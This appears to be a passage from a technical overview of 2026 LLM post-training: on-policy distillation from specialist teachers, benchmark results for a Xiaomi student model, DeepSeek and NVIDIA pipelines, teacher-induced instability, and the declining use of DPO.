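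The average of A_t over the student's own tokens is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Distillation therefore uses the same kind of penalty as the shared objective behind DPO and GRPO, but with the teacher in place of the reference model and no separate reward. It doesn't need a group of responses. If the teacher is the same size as the student, one response takes about 10NL of compute, not counting training the teachers.

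Some of Xiaomi's results were:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, but it fell well short on web search and got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher was its own earlier version. The Xiaomi team's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong.

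DeepSeek trains each specialist with SFT and then GRPO. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten of these specialists completely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from mixed rewards. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

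NVIDIA uses a similar approach for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It runs SFT, RLVR and a short distillation stage, then trains the specialists and distils them over several rounds. Upstage merges twelve specialists in Solar Open 2 (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), and *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four.

A stronger teacher can make training less stable. *MOPD* (2026) reports replacing the mathematics teacher of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a much larger Qwen3 model of different origin. Training became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. Specialist teachers trained from the student's own SFT checkpoint are safer because they assign reasonable probabilities to the text the student generates.

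### Where DPO is still in use

Olmo 3, a recent open reasoning model, has a DPO stage. Ettinger and colleagues write that such models have generally moved away from preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as the one exception. The post-training pipelines described for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 have no DPO stage, and neither does the one in NVIDIA's overview of Nemotron 3 Ultra. These are only a few reports, so other 2026 recipes may well use DPO.

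These developers still train on preferences, but they do it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has the model grade responses against rubrics, and improves its grading with reinforcement learning too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a chat specialist that NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF, using a reward model that compares each response with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B. DPO's main advantage is its simplicity, which matters less to a company that already runs large-scale sampling for reasoning and can add chat prompts with little extra engineering work. A team without that infrastructure still has good reason to use DPO.

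Much less is known about closed models. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use MOPD but gives no source. The estimate that post-training takes 55% of computing at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not from the companies, and the figures for later quarters are projections. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether either company uses GRPO, DPO or something else.
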